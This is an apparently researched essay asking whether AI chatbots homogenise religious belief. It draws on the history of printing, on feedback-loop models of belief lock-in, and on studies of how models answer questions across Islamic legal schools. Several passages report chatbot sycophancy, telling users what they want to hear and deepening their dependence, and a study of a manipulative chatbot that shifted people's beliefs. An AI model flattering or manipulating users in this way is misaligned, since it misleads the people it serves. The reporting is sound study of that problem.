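The evidence that Ottoman sultans banned printing is poor. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to a rumour about two sultans that began in early modern Europe. Ottomans adopted it in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians repeated it until it seemed like fact. Schwartz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), says that the available sources do not support it. Europeans wanted to explain why Ottomans did not print, because they assumed that print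 inevitably transformed any society that had it. Schwartz thinks many scholars still assume this, including some who doubt the ban.

Jewish refugees had presses in Istanbul from 1493, but Muslims did not start one there until the 1720s. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, describes a decree of 1727 in which the sultan listed as many as ten benefits of printing. The first books, in 1729, came with a supporting fatwa, according to Scott Reese. But The Wilson Quarterly's *The Islamic Word* reports that the approval covered secular works, and that scribes were to keep copying Islamic texts by hand. Reese also notes J.R. Osborn's suggestion that any earlier ban may have applied only to certain kinds of text. Printing in Arabic and Turkish did not begin in earnest until the nineteenth century, and nobody has fully explained the delay.

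### What print did to Muslim scholars

Robinson offers an explanation that does not depend on a ban, though only as a personal feeling about the evidence. He thinks printing threatened the whole basis on which Muslims decided whose knowledge to trust. Muslims traditionally passed on knowledge from person to person. A student would hear a book from a teacher, read it back with an explanation, and receive an *ijaza*, a licence to teach it, which recorded the student's *sanad*, or chain of teachers, back to the author. A printed copy, however, could reach a reader who had no teacher.

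In nineteenth-century India, Muslim scholars took up printing anyway. The British had replaced Muslim rulers, Christian missionaries were attacking Islam in the streets and in print, and the scholars hoped that better-informed Muslims could keep the faith alive without a Muslim state. Books had also been scarce. One scholar remembered when Delhi had only eighteen copies of Bukhari, a major hadith collection, and three students living in different parts of the city had to share a copy of another work.

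The scholars meant books to support teachers, not replace them. Ashraf Ali Thanawi, who wrote a popular guide for Muslim women, told readers to show any book to a scholar before reading it. But print runs could reach ten thousand, and translators attempted at least a dozen Urdu versions of the Qur'an during the century. As Robinson puts it, "any Ahmad, Mahmud or Muhammad" could now consult the classics without a teacher and claim to speak for Islam.

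Some did so with great effect. Saiyid Ahmad Khan, largely self-taught, argued that the Qur'an and modern science could not conflict. Abul Ala Maududi, also educated outside the religious colleges, argued that devout Muslims should take control of the state and run it by Islamic law. Robinson considers both schools of thought products of print. Several rival movements also arose in the same period, some led by trained scholars.

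This is reasonable evidence that print helped to displace scholars as interpreters, and it is evidence against both homogenisation and stagnation. It is harder to say how much print contributed because, as Robinson acknowledges, British rule, religious revival and the fear of being a minority encouraged the same change. The press also gave scholars a great deal of political influence while it undermined their monopoly on teaching. Robinson expected their authority to keep declining until they resembled Western professors who wear gowns on special occasions. More than thirty years later, the seminary at Deoband still answers questions about touch and ablution, so the decline has at least been slower than he expected.

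### When books replaced parents

The strongest precedent for print making religion more uniform comes from Orthodox Jews in the twentieth century. Haym Soloveitchik's 1994 essay *Rupture and Reconstruction* describes a community in which people used to learn most religious practice by copying their parents. This inherited practice had authority even when it did not match the books. For example, Jews ate fish on the Sabbath, even though the law forbids sorting on that day and taking the bones out of a fish looks very much like sorting. Rabbis assumed that so many observant people could not have been sinning for centuries, and looked for a justification afterwards.

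Soloveitchik's best example is the amount of matzah, unleavened bread, that a Jew must eat on the first night of Passover. The law sets the minimum at the size of an olive, and people ate about as much as they had seen their parents eat. In the eighteenth century some of the most respected scholars in Europe calculated that the usual measure for solid food should roughly double, but hardly anyone changed their practice. In an essay published around 1940, a rabbi known as the Hazon Ish also called for about twice the usual amount. Within a decade his view was beginning to affect ordinary practice, and by the 1990s it was close to obligatory among younger Orthodox Jews.

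The calculation had been in print for almost two hundred years, so print alone cannot explain the change. Soloveitchik attributes it to migration, the destruction of Jewish life in eastern Europe and the effects of modern society. People who had lost the way of life they used to imitate, or who had grown up without it, looked for certainty in books. This suggests AI will displace human teachers most easily where something else has already weakened them.

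Books could make practice more uniform even when their authors disagreed. Soloveitchik observes that readers faced with several opinions tried to satisfy as many as possible, which usually meant following the strictest. Faraz Rabbani similarly advises washing again after touching one's spouse, because scholars differ. A chatbot that lists every school's view could therefore push anxious users towards the same cautious practice. This is only a guess, but it is a good reason not to assume that showing people disagreement will keep their behaviour varied.

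In the essay, Soloveitchik interprets a community he belongs to. He says it contains no new facts and asks readers to judge it by their own experience. Hillel Goldberg, in *Responding to "Rupture and Reconstruction"*, questions its evidence and methods, and The Jewish Press (2022) notes that Soloveitchik considered parts of the essay's enthusiastic reception serious misunderstandings. The matzah story is still hard to dismiss, because a similar argument failed in one century and succeeded in another.

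### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Standardising a text does not standardise its interpretation, but this is less reassuring about AI than it sounds, because AI can standardise interpretation too. If a man's wife has touched his arm, a printed Qur'an leaves him to work out what the relevant verse requires of him, or to ask someone. If he asks a chatbot in his own words, he can get something close to a ruling.

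The printed works most like AI interpreters are practical handbooks. Soloveitchik describes many new books that explained Jewish law in modern Hebrew or English, for people who wanted a usable answer without working through the sources. An older way of thinking distinguished knowledge, which a student had to work to get from the texts, from information, which was merely passed from person to person, "usually in response to a question". This description of information also fits what a chatbot provides. The handbooks appeared as practice was becoming stricter and, in cases like the matzah, more uniform, so they are a more worrying precedent than the Cairo Qur'an.

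Unlike a handbook, a chatbot can also adapt to the reader. It could preserve differences that a popular handbook would reduce, by giving a Hanafi the Hanafi rule and a Maliki the Maliki one. It could equally tell people whatever they seem to want to hear, a tendency in language models known as sycophancy. Thanawi's safeguard would not work in either case, because a scholar can approve a book before anyone reads it, but a general chatbot writes its answer only after the user asks.

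Outsiders have fewer ways to add their dissent to an AI's answers than to a printed book. Isserles's glosses ended up beside Karo's rulings because printers in Kraków could reissue the code with additions. A rabbi who objects to an answer from ChatGPT can publish a rebuttal, but cannot make it appear next to the answer when the next person asks. Only the designers could decide to show rival opinions together, as the printed page did.

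AI may also reach people whom print never did. In the early 1990s Robinson estimated literacy at 20% in Bangladesh and 36% in India, and doubted that print would ever influence Muslims as deeply as it had Western Christians. Robinson thought radio and recorded sermons suited a tradition that had always preferred speech. People who can't read can use a chatbot that listens and talks, so chatbots could displace teachers in places where books had little effect.

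Chatbots can also be revised much faster than printed books. The Cairo edition of 1952 made hundreds of changes to the 1924 text, and scholars can list them because copies of both survive. Saudi Arabia could not recall 317 million Qur'ans. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change the answers for every user overnight. This is useful if the chatbot has been inventing hadith. But a change in how it presents a disputed ruling would take effect just as quickly, and users would have nothing to compare it with unless somebody had saved the old answers. Everyone could get the same answer this month and a different one the next. The answers would then be uniform but lack the fixity that, in Eisenstein's account, let scholars find and correct each other's mistakes.

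Finally, how readers interpret a book doesn't change its text. If a million people misunderstand a verse of the Qur'an, the next printing will still have the same words, but developers may train the next language model partly on what those people have written.

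## How would the feedback loop work, and has it been observed?

Researchers have observed parts of the feedback loop in experiments with people, but they have apparently not yet tracked a belief through the whole loop, from people to a model, back to people and into the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find the loop among real users. It found some evidence for the loop and some against it in a year of chatbot conversations.

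### What each step requires

Suppose slightly more online text gives the Shafi'i ruling on touching one's spouse than the Hanafi one. The feedback loop will widen that gap only if several things happen in sequence.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that some groups write more online, or get more attention there, and so can count for more in training. Developers have to train models on this uneven text, in which how often a view appears need not match how many people hold it.

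The model then has to give the more common answer more often than it appears in the text. If 53% of the text gave the Shafi'i answer and the model gave it 53% of the time, the model would pass the imbalance on without adding to it. Post-training can exaggerate a small preference, and so can much simpler systems. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. "More sad" was right half the time, but people chose it 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

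The exaggeration came from inconsistent answers. When the researchers gave the network correct labels and switched enough of them to create the same 3-point lean, its answers also leaned by 3 points. Given random labels with that lean, it labeled every set sad, because the more common label was the only pattern it could learn. A language model may be in a similar position when someone asks about touch without mentioning a school. Nothing in the question indicates which ruling fits, so the best prediction is the more common one.

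For the loop to work, the user has to believe the answer and keep believing it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study with 1,035 participants, found that conversations with a manipulative chatbot shifted people's beliefs. But it measured beliefs only immediately after the conversations, so some people may have changed back within a day.

A sycophantic model would tell a Hanafi that the Hanafis are right and a Shafi'i that the Shafi'is are, which would make both more confident without bringing their views any closer. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers increased people's trust in AI and their dependence on it. Dohnány et al. describe a loop of this kind within one person's conversations, where the chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases reinforce a harmful belief without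 any retraining of the model. Qiu and colleagues expect that personalised models would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

The new belief also has to leave a trace that developers collect, such as a forum post or a rating of a chatbot's answer. A man who reads the Hanafi ruling and stops rewashing without telling anyone leaves no such trace. When people write about what they have learned, developers can't remove the AI's influence by filtering out AI-written text, because a person wrote the text. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes this point and questions whether an AI-free record of human behaviour still exists.

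AI-rewritten text could add to the effect. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) put texts through 100 rounds of AI rewriting. Readers found the results more polished and credible than the originals, although the rewriting had degraded facts and removed some perspectives.

Finally, developers have to train the next model on enough of this new text to outweigh everything else. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) notes that when researchers train each model on the previous model's output, the results become narrower over the generations. Religious traditions have an advantage because their old law books still exist. A medieval Hanafi manual will contain the same ruling in every future training set, though it may make up a smaller share of the text.

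The loop depends on whether a belief is stronger after a full circuit than it was at the start. A weak step doesn't necessarily stop the loop, because a strong one elsewhere can compensate.

### A model with a threshold

Qiu and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model. It has *N* agents, one AI and its users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every agent measures the number with some random error. An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements, and its confidence in that belief grows steadily as the measurements accumulate.

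Each agent also hears what others believe and combines this with its private belief to form an aggregate belief, giving more weight to more confident sources. Agents disclose only their aggregate beliefs, so a listener can't tell how much of another agent's confidence comes from its own measurements and how much from hearsay.

A grid of numbers called the trust matrix, *W*, sets how much each agent trusts each of the others. A trust of 1 means taking someone's stated confidence at face value, 0.1 means treating it as a tenth of what they claim, and 0 means ignoring them. If *q*(*t*) lists every agent's total confidence at step *t*, and *p*(*t*) lists the part that comes from their own measurements, then

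*q*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t* + 1) + *W* × *q*(*t*)

In this version, users don't talk to each other. The AI gives each user's belief a trust of λ1, which represents how strongly it learns from users' preferences. Each user gives the AI's belief a trust of λ2.

The problem is double counting. Suppose a user is fairly sure that touch breaks purity and tells the AI. The AI combines this with what other users have told it and gives back the result. The user becomes more confident because they take the reply as an independent opinion, although it partly consists of their own view. The AI then learns from that extra confidence as if it were new evidence.

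In each round of this loop, the AI multiplies the confidence of each of the *N* − 1 users by λ1 and adds up the results. Each user then multiplies the AI's total by λ2 and adds it to their own confidence. Each round therefore multiplies the echoed confidence by (*N* − 1) × λ1 × λ2. If this product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and everyone's belief approaches the true value. If it is above 1, the echoes get stronger.

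With 100 users and one AI, *N* is 101, and a small difference in trust decides the outcome.

| Trust each way | (*N* − 1) × λ1 × λ2 | What one unit of echoed confidence becomes after ten circuits | Where beliefs end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | The true value |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | The true value, but with too much confidence on the way |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | A false value |

Qiu and colleagues checked the threshold by running the model 15 times with each of three products (0.9, 1.0 and 1.1). Every run at 1.1 settled on a false value.

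Above the threshold, echoed confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount at each step, so errors in the earliest measurements never get corrected. Users could still find the truth by averaging their own measurements, but they give those measurements almost no weight. Even a user who trusts the AI very little eventually defers to it, because its stated confidence grows without limit. Real people would presumably become suspicious well before that.

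The model also counts any value that isn't exactly right as "false", and with 100 users the early measurements might average out to something quite close to the true value. The theorem shows that a belief stops improving, but not how wrong it is.

Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak, and for large groups it looks worryingly easy to meet. With a million users, trust of 0.001 each way is enough to reach the threshold. But they add in a footnote that people tend to reduce their trust as a group grows, so a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private discussion with five friends.

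This caveat could reverse the result. If the AI simply averaged its 100 users' beliefs, giving each user a trust of 0.01, lock-in would require λ2 to be above 1, so users would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Some believers might well do that, particularly with scripture in a language they can't read. The paper doesn't estimate either kind of trust for any real chatbot, so we can't tell from the model whether ChatGPT or Claude is above the threshold. As its authors acknowledge, the model also leaves out forces that could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people.

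### A hundred artificial users

Beliefs in the model are numbers, so Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people and an expert they consulted. The expert knew only what those people believed. The four topics, which included whether population decline is good for future generations, came from r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. In each round, the expert read the people's beliefs and stated a view, and the people then revised their beliefs.

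On all four topics, the agents' beliefs ended up clustered near one extreme. One topic was whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. The agents were divided on this at first, with an average belief near the middle of the scale, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them held the same strong view.

The instructions probably encouraged this. The researchers told agents that the expert knew the subject, forbade them to call the issue complex, and required an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words. Under those rules, a mufti could hardly explain that the schools differ on touch. The agents also got no new evidence between rounds, and nobody retrained a model.

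An earlier design shows how easily such a simulation can produce lock-in by accident. Simulated users edited a shared list of 100 statements after consulting an AI tutor that could read the list. In one of three runs, every statement ended up being about research integrity, and in another, about the thalamus, a part of the brain. But the list had a maximum length, so the lowest-ranked statements dropped off in every round. When the researchers removed the limit, the lock-in disappeared. They reported this and abandoned the design. The result may still be a useful warning about chatbots, because a short answer can also include only a limited number of views.

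### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over 12 months. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, then extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with general subjects at the top and specific ones at the bottom. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts that most concerned morality, politics or religion, which they called value-laden.

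Their main measure of diversity depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. It is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts in users' messages fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference on value-laden subjects.

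They also tested whether the trend bent downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on that date would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, they found a downward bend at all three switches they could test. For one switch, though, they found no significant result on four of the five other measures.

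The mix of users could have changed at each switch, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six estimates pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure had a *p*-value of 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Qiu and colleagues call all this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity fell at updates. They couldn't rule out every other influence that changed over time, and four months of GPT-4 data were missing. OpenAI may not have trained its models on these conversations, so the argument also assumes that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. A new version might also change what people talk about just by being better at certain tasks, without having learned from users' earlier beliefs.

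A bigger problem for religion is that the study measured the subjects people raised, which are a poor guide to what they believed. A Shafi'i who writes that touch breaks purity and a Hanafi who denies it would both contribute concepts like "ablution" and "prayer", so the measure might hardly change if every Hanafi became a Shafi'i. It could also fall without anyone changing their mind, if people stopped asking about Zoroastrian funerals.

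*Doom Researching* (2026) treats the study as partial support for the loop and concludes that the effect is at least detectable in existing data. That seems a little generous, because a shift in what people used chatbots for could have produced the change in the data at the updates. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are a weak guide to current chatbots.

### Trials with people

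Experiments can rule out some of these alternatives. Glickman and Sharot had a new group of people judge the faces, see the biased network's answer, and decide whether to change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers also drifted, even though they gave these before seeing the network's. They called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad before interacting with the network, and 61% by the final block of trials.

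The bias did not grow when people learned from other people. When participants saw the network's answers but thought they came from a human, their bias grew less than when they knew the source was AI. This is good evidence that AI can enlarge a small bias and pass it on to new people. But nobody trained a second network on the new group's answers, so the experiment did not complete the loop. The task also had a right answer, and people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate.

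In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a dispute. They filled grids of 25 positions with statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, with a slight majority on one side. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. Some grids contained only people, some only AI, and some an equal mix of the two.

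Final polarisation, measured as the variance of the opinions, was 0.45 in the human grid, 0.36 on average across the AI grids and 0.20 in the mixed grid. In the mixed grid, all the statements denying that red meat causes these diseases disappeared. A scholar who values *ikhtilaf* might not welcome that result, though researchers who worry about polarisation probably would.

But the human and mixed grids each ran only once, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The instructions also favoured agreement. When the researchers asked AI participants for their own opinions instead, polarisation in the AI grids stayed at 0.57. Because new participants joined in every round, the experiment shows which statements survived, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

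*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a contrasting result from Shiiku and colleagues, who studied networks that repeatedly revised stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while networks of humans and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. The effect of adding AI to a group may therefore depend a lot on the task.

None of these trials retrained a model on what people produced after exposure to an earlier model. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation*, this closed loop remained unstudied as of June 2026.

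### Other models of shrinking knowledge

A population can also lose knowledge without becoming overconfident. Peterson introduced the term "knowledge collapse" for the progressive narrowing of the information available to people. As *Doom Researching* explains it, models tend to produce answers near the centre of their training data, people mostly see those answers, and what they then write draws the next model further towards the centre. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that chatbots are becoming easier to consult than alternatives such as libraries. People can forget a minority ruling this way even if its text survives, unread, in a library.

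*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes and criticises another version of the feedback loop, developed by the economist Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues. In this version, people who work something out for themselves also add to shared knowledge, but they aren't rewarded for adding to it. An accurate AI lets them skip the work. Shared knowledge then deteriorates, and eventually the AI's answers do too, because they depend on it.

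According to the critique, this collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI has met their immediate needs. Religious learning may be fairly resistant, since many Jews and Muslims regard study as an act of worship as well as a way of getting answers.

The model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by a different group that includes Acemoglu, is more useful for working out whose views would spread. Each person starts with one piece of information and never gets any more. People then repeatedly average their contacts' beliefs with the output of an AI that keeps learning from everyone's current beliefs. They always end up agreeing, and the model shows whose starting beliefs count most in that agreement. It can't show that AI causes uniformity, because people would end up agreeing even without the AI.

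For example, suppose a majority group makes up two thirds of a population, and people are five times as likely to be in contact with a member of their own group as with a member of the other. If everyone's information counted equally, the majority would have 67% of the influence. Social contact alone gives it 76%, because its members mostly hear each other. Suppose there is also an AI that gives the majority 90% of the weight in its training, replaces half its output at each step, and supplies 30% of what goes into each person's belief. By the model's formula, the majority's influence then rises to 84%.

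Developers can't easily fix this by giving the minority extra weight in training. Acemoglu and colleagues find that doing so helps only when the groups are moderately segregated, and otherwise makes things worse. They also find a risk in retraining quickly. With slow enough updates, some choices of training weights reliably improve on having no AI across the range of social conditions they consider, but above a certain speed essentially none do.

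They also find that separate local systems, each trained on the people who know most about its subject, make beliefs more accurate than they would be without AI. Replacing these with one global system makes beliefs about at least one subject less accurate. This result depends on the assumption that the community that knows a subject best trusts the local system for that subject more than other communities do, which may not be true of a popular app.

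### What carries over to religion

Qiu and colleagues assume that there is a true value and that users keep measuring it. Some religious questions come fairly close to this. What Abu Hanifa taught about touch is a matter of historical record, and a reader of Arabic can check it in his school's books. If a chatbot invented a ruling and enough people repeated it, their model would describe reasonably well how the mistake became established.

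The question of which school is right about touch is different, because a believer never gets a fresh measurement of whether God requires another washing. This removes one of the safeguards that researchers have found in other settings. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* discusses work on Rogers' paradox, in which people gain from copying others instead of learning for themselves, but the population as a whole ends up no better off. In that work, people avoid the problem if they can relearn something for themselves after a copied answer fails. A Shafi'i who follows the wrong school's rule and prays without washing gets no sign of the mistake, unlike a cook who copies a bad recipe and tastes the result.

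The threshold also has little to do with variety. In the original model, everyone ends up agreeing, on the truth below the threshold and on a false value above it, so a tradition with four accepted answers can't occur. Acemoglu and colleagues note that other models do produce lasting disagreement, typically because some people don't fully update their beliefs. The schools of law work a little like this, in that a Shafi'i mufti doesn't move closer to the Hanafi position every time a Hanafi states it.

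The model also has little to do with stagnation in a religious tradition, despite the paper's subtitle, "Stagnation by Algorithm". Its agents consider the same question forever, and their estimate of the answer stagnates. A tradition can also stagnate by failing to take up new questions, but the model doesn't include this.

The model would fit religion better with a small change that is not in the paper. Suppose that users keep hearing from local teachers instead of measuring a truth, and that the teachers in two equally large communities disagree. The belief could be how often a person should wash again after touching a spouse, which Shafi'i teachers put at 100% of the time and Hanafi teachers at 0%. The AI has no source except its users, who trust it as before.

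Below the threshold, the two communities now stay apart, but the AI closes a fraction of the gap equal to (*N* − 1) × λ1 × λ2. With 100 users and trust of 0.05 each way, that fraction is a quarter, and the communities settle at 87.5% and 12.5%. With trust of 0.09, they settle at 59.5% and 40.5%. At or above the threshold, the gap disappears.

In this version, an AI can make belief much more uniform without any lock-in. The local teachers are also the only thing keeping the communities' beliefs different. A believer without a teacher has nothing to weigh against the AI's pooled answer, so belief would become even more uniform if the AI displaced the teachers.

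The adapted model still assumes that people treat the AI's answer as evidence about their own obligations. A Shafi'i who realises that the answer mixes several schools can discount it, which would bring λ2 close to zero. Averages also represent rulings poorly, since no school teaches that people should wash again 59.5% of the time.

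## Do AI systems give everyone the same religious answer?

AI systems do not all give the same answers to religious questions. Different models lean towards different schools of Islamic law, and they differ in which religions they encourage people to join. There is better evidence that they share a secular, therapeutic style of personal advice that rarely mentions religion. Researchers have hardly tested how often chatbots fail to mention that scholars disagree, although this omission may matter more than either pattern.

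These kinds of sameness can occur separately. A chatbot that gives the Hanafi answer to nearly every question of ritual law favours one school. One that gives the Hanafi answer on touching one's spouse and the Maliki answer on fasting may favour no school overall, but it still doesn't tell people who ask about touch that the schools disagree. A chatbot that sends a grieving widow to a therapist and never mentions a priest responds in secular terms without taking sides in any religious dispute.

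### How alike are chatbots' answers in general?

The best-known evidence that AI systems give similar answers has little to do with religion. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with ChatGPT, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor, and repeated each request 50 times per model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

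Whether a similarity score of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, though they give this only as a reference for the scale. Such answers, like a metaphor about time and an advertisement for phone cases, will differ whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding comparison, between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

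Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but leave open whether one exists.

Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues had described the models' metaphors for time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. In 2,150 of the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90% compared time to a river and only about 3% to weaving. The rest included many rare comparisons.

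That tail came mostly from replies that listed several metaphors. When Schaeffer and colleagues put a similar request to 15 newer models, most replies offered one metaphor, but 132 of the 750 offered a list, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those lists. The models could evidently produce unusual metaphors, but most of the variety disappeared when they gave only one. A chatbot that gives one school's ruling on touch may likewise be leaving out other schools' rulings that it could have produced.

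Neither study compared the models with people. Writers have likened time to a river since antiquity, and human poets might do so nearly as often as the models. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) offers a partial answer, using a simple test that doesn't require measuring similarity of meaning. Parikh asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, usually eight times each. In 28 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of all the answers.

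For 20 of the categories, Parikh had figures on the first answers that American students gave around 2004. On average, each group's most common answer made up 69% of replies for the models and 36% for the students. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of the students'. This is good evidence that models' answers are more uniform than people's when they have to choose one of many acceptable answers, although the two groups did slightly different tasks.

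In one exception, the models' answers were more varied than the students' by Parikh's measure. Asked to name a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest across countries such as Japan, France and Canada. But the students' answers reflected where they lived, and Malaysian students would presumably have named Malaysia. Religious practice often depends on where people live too. A Malaysian who washes again after touching a spouse is usually following the people around them, and a model that chose schools of Islamic law at random would not reproduce that pattern.

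Parikh also found that much of the narrowing happens when developers fine-tune a model on example answers, before they train it on people's preferences. In one open model, the share of replies matching the most common answer across all 105 models rose from 23% to 54% at that stage and hardly changed later. Part of that increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. The untuned model already tended to rank the most common answer first, so the example answers probably strengthened a tendency it had learned from ordinary text.

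Preference training could still add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, then compared the ratings with scores from reward models, which developers use to automatically score answers in place of human raters. The scores matched the ratings less well when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Some of that drop is inevitable, since any scorer looks worse when there is little difference to detect. But even a slight, accidental preference for one school's answer in a reward model could start the amplification that Dierking and colleagues describe.

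Asking for something different helps less than it seems to. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for more original metaphors, the most common idea made up a smaller share of the answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. People who ask a chatbot for a less common religious opinion might also all get the same one. If a question has four accepted answers, though, hearing a second one would still be an improvement.

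None of this shows how a model answers a religious question. "Name a virtue" was one of the least uniform categories in the census, with honesty making up only 23% of the answers.

### Do models favour one school of law?

The most direct test of whether AI systems give everyone the same religious answer is a set of 800 questions created by Abdelaal and colleagues, each with one correct answer for every Sunni school. They used AI models to extract rulings from an encyclopedia of the four schools, which al-Azhar had commissioned, and to write the questions. An al-Azhar professor checked 213 of their 4,000 questions on Islamic law and approved 207. They then put the 800 questions in Arabic to 26 models, which had to reply with a single letter.

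The models did not share a favourite school, and their leanings were modest. Gemini 3 Flash chose each school about equally often. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and models designed for Arabic chose the Hanafi answer about 32% to 33% of the time. More accurate models tended to choose more evenly among the schools, with some exceptions. The tested models were available around the beginning of 2026, and companies have since replaced most of the leading ones.

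The researchers' statistics do not seem to fit these figures. The researchers report that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a leaning too large to put down to chance, after allowing for having tested 26 models. Their chi-squared test compares the number of answers each school received with the 200 expected if the model had no leaning. GPT-5.1 must have chosen the Hanbali answer about 285 times, 85 more than expected. Squaring 85 and dividing by 200 gives about 36. Even if the other schools share the remaining 515 answers equally, they add another 12. The total is therefore at least 48, far above the cut-off of about 14.9.

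| Model | What the researchers report | What it would mean with 800 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.6% Hanbali, not significant after correction | Chi-squared of at least 48, clearly significant |
| Arabic-language models | 32–33% Hanafi, not significant after correction | Chi-squared of at least 20, also significant |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Chi-squared of 16.06, significant after correction | No school above about 31% |

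If the test used all 800 answers, the only model Abdelaal and colleagues single out would have a smaller leaning than GPT-5.1. They also write that GPT-5.1 "significantly favours" the Hanbali school, presumably referring to the result before the correction. Both statements about GPT-5.1 could be true if the test used roughly 130 to 250 answers. Perhaps they tested a subset, but they don't mention one. The percentages may well be right, but the claim that only one model has a real leaning is doubtful.

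Their explanation for the Arabic-language models also looks wrong. They suggest that the Hanafi leaning may come from training text from the Gulf, where they believe Hanafi law is most common. But Saudi Arabia, by far the largest Gulf Arab state, is mostly Hanbali, and the Hanafi school is strongest in places like Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia. The leaning might have some other cause, such as the amount of Hanafi law in Arabic books, but this is only a guess.

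An even split between schools can also hide a strong preference for one ruling when several schools' options give the same ruling. In the published example, a woman who has been married before wants to marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option the marriage is valid, and under the other three, which are worded slightly differently, it is invalid. A model that chose each school equally often on questions like this would call the marriage invalid 75% of the time. Its choice among the three similar options might also depend more on their wording than on any preference for a school.

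The test is useful for measuring whether a model is fair to the schools, but a perfectly balanced model could still give every user the same answers. Suppose a model gives the Hanafi ruling on 200 questions, the Maliki ruling on another 200, and so on. Everyone who asks about touch could still get the same ruling. If a whole population followed the model's advice, they would all practise the same combination of rulings, one that no school teaches. The Malaysian mufti's office tried to prevent that kind of mixing when it borrowed a Hanafi ruling.

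Believers who know their school can ask about it directly, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 87% to 92% of questions about a particular school correctly, depending on the school. The best models therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about all four schools, even if their answers present only one. But these questions were multiple choice, and recognising the right ruling among four options is easier than writing it out. Abdelaal and colleagues found that models sometimes gave another school's ruling even when the question named a school.

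### Which religions do models encourage people to join?

Models also differ in how they treat whole religions. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) studied what 20 models tell someone who is thinking of converting. They wrote 182 messages, one for every possible move between 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic. In each message, the imaginary user had belonged to one religion for life, felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. GPT-5.4, one of the 20 models, scored each reply from 1 for strong discouragement to 7 for strong encouragement. Six people also scored 28 of the replies and mostly agreed with GPT-5.4.

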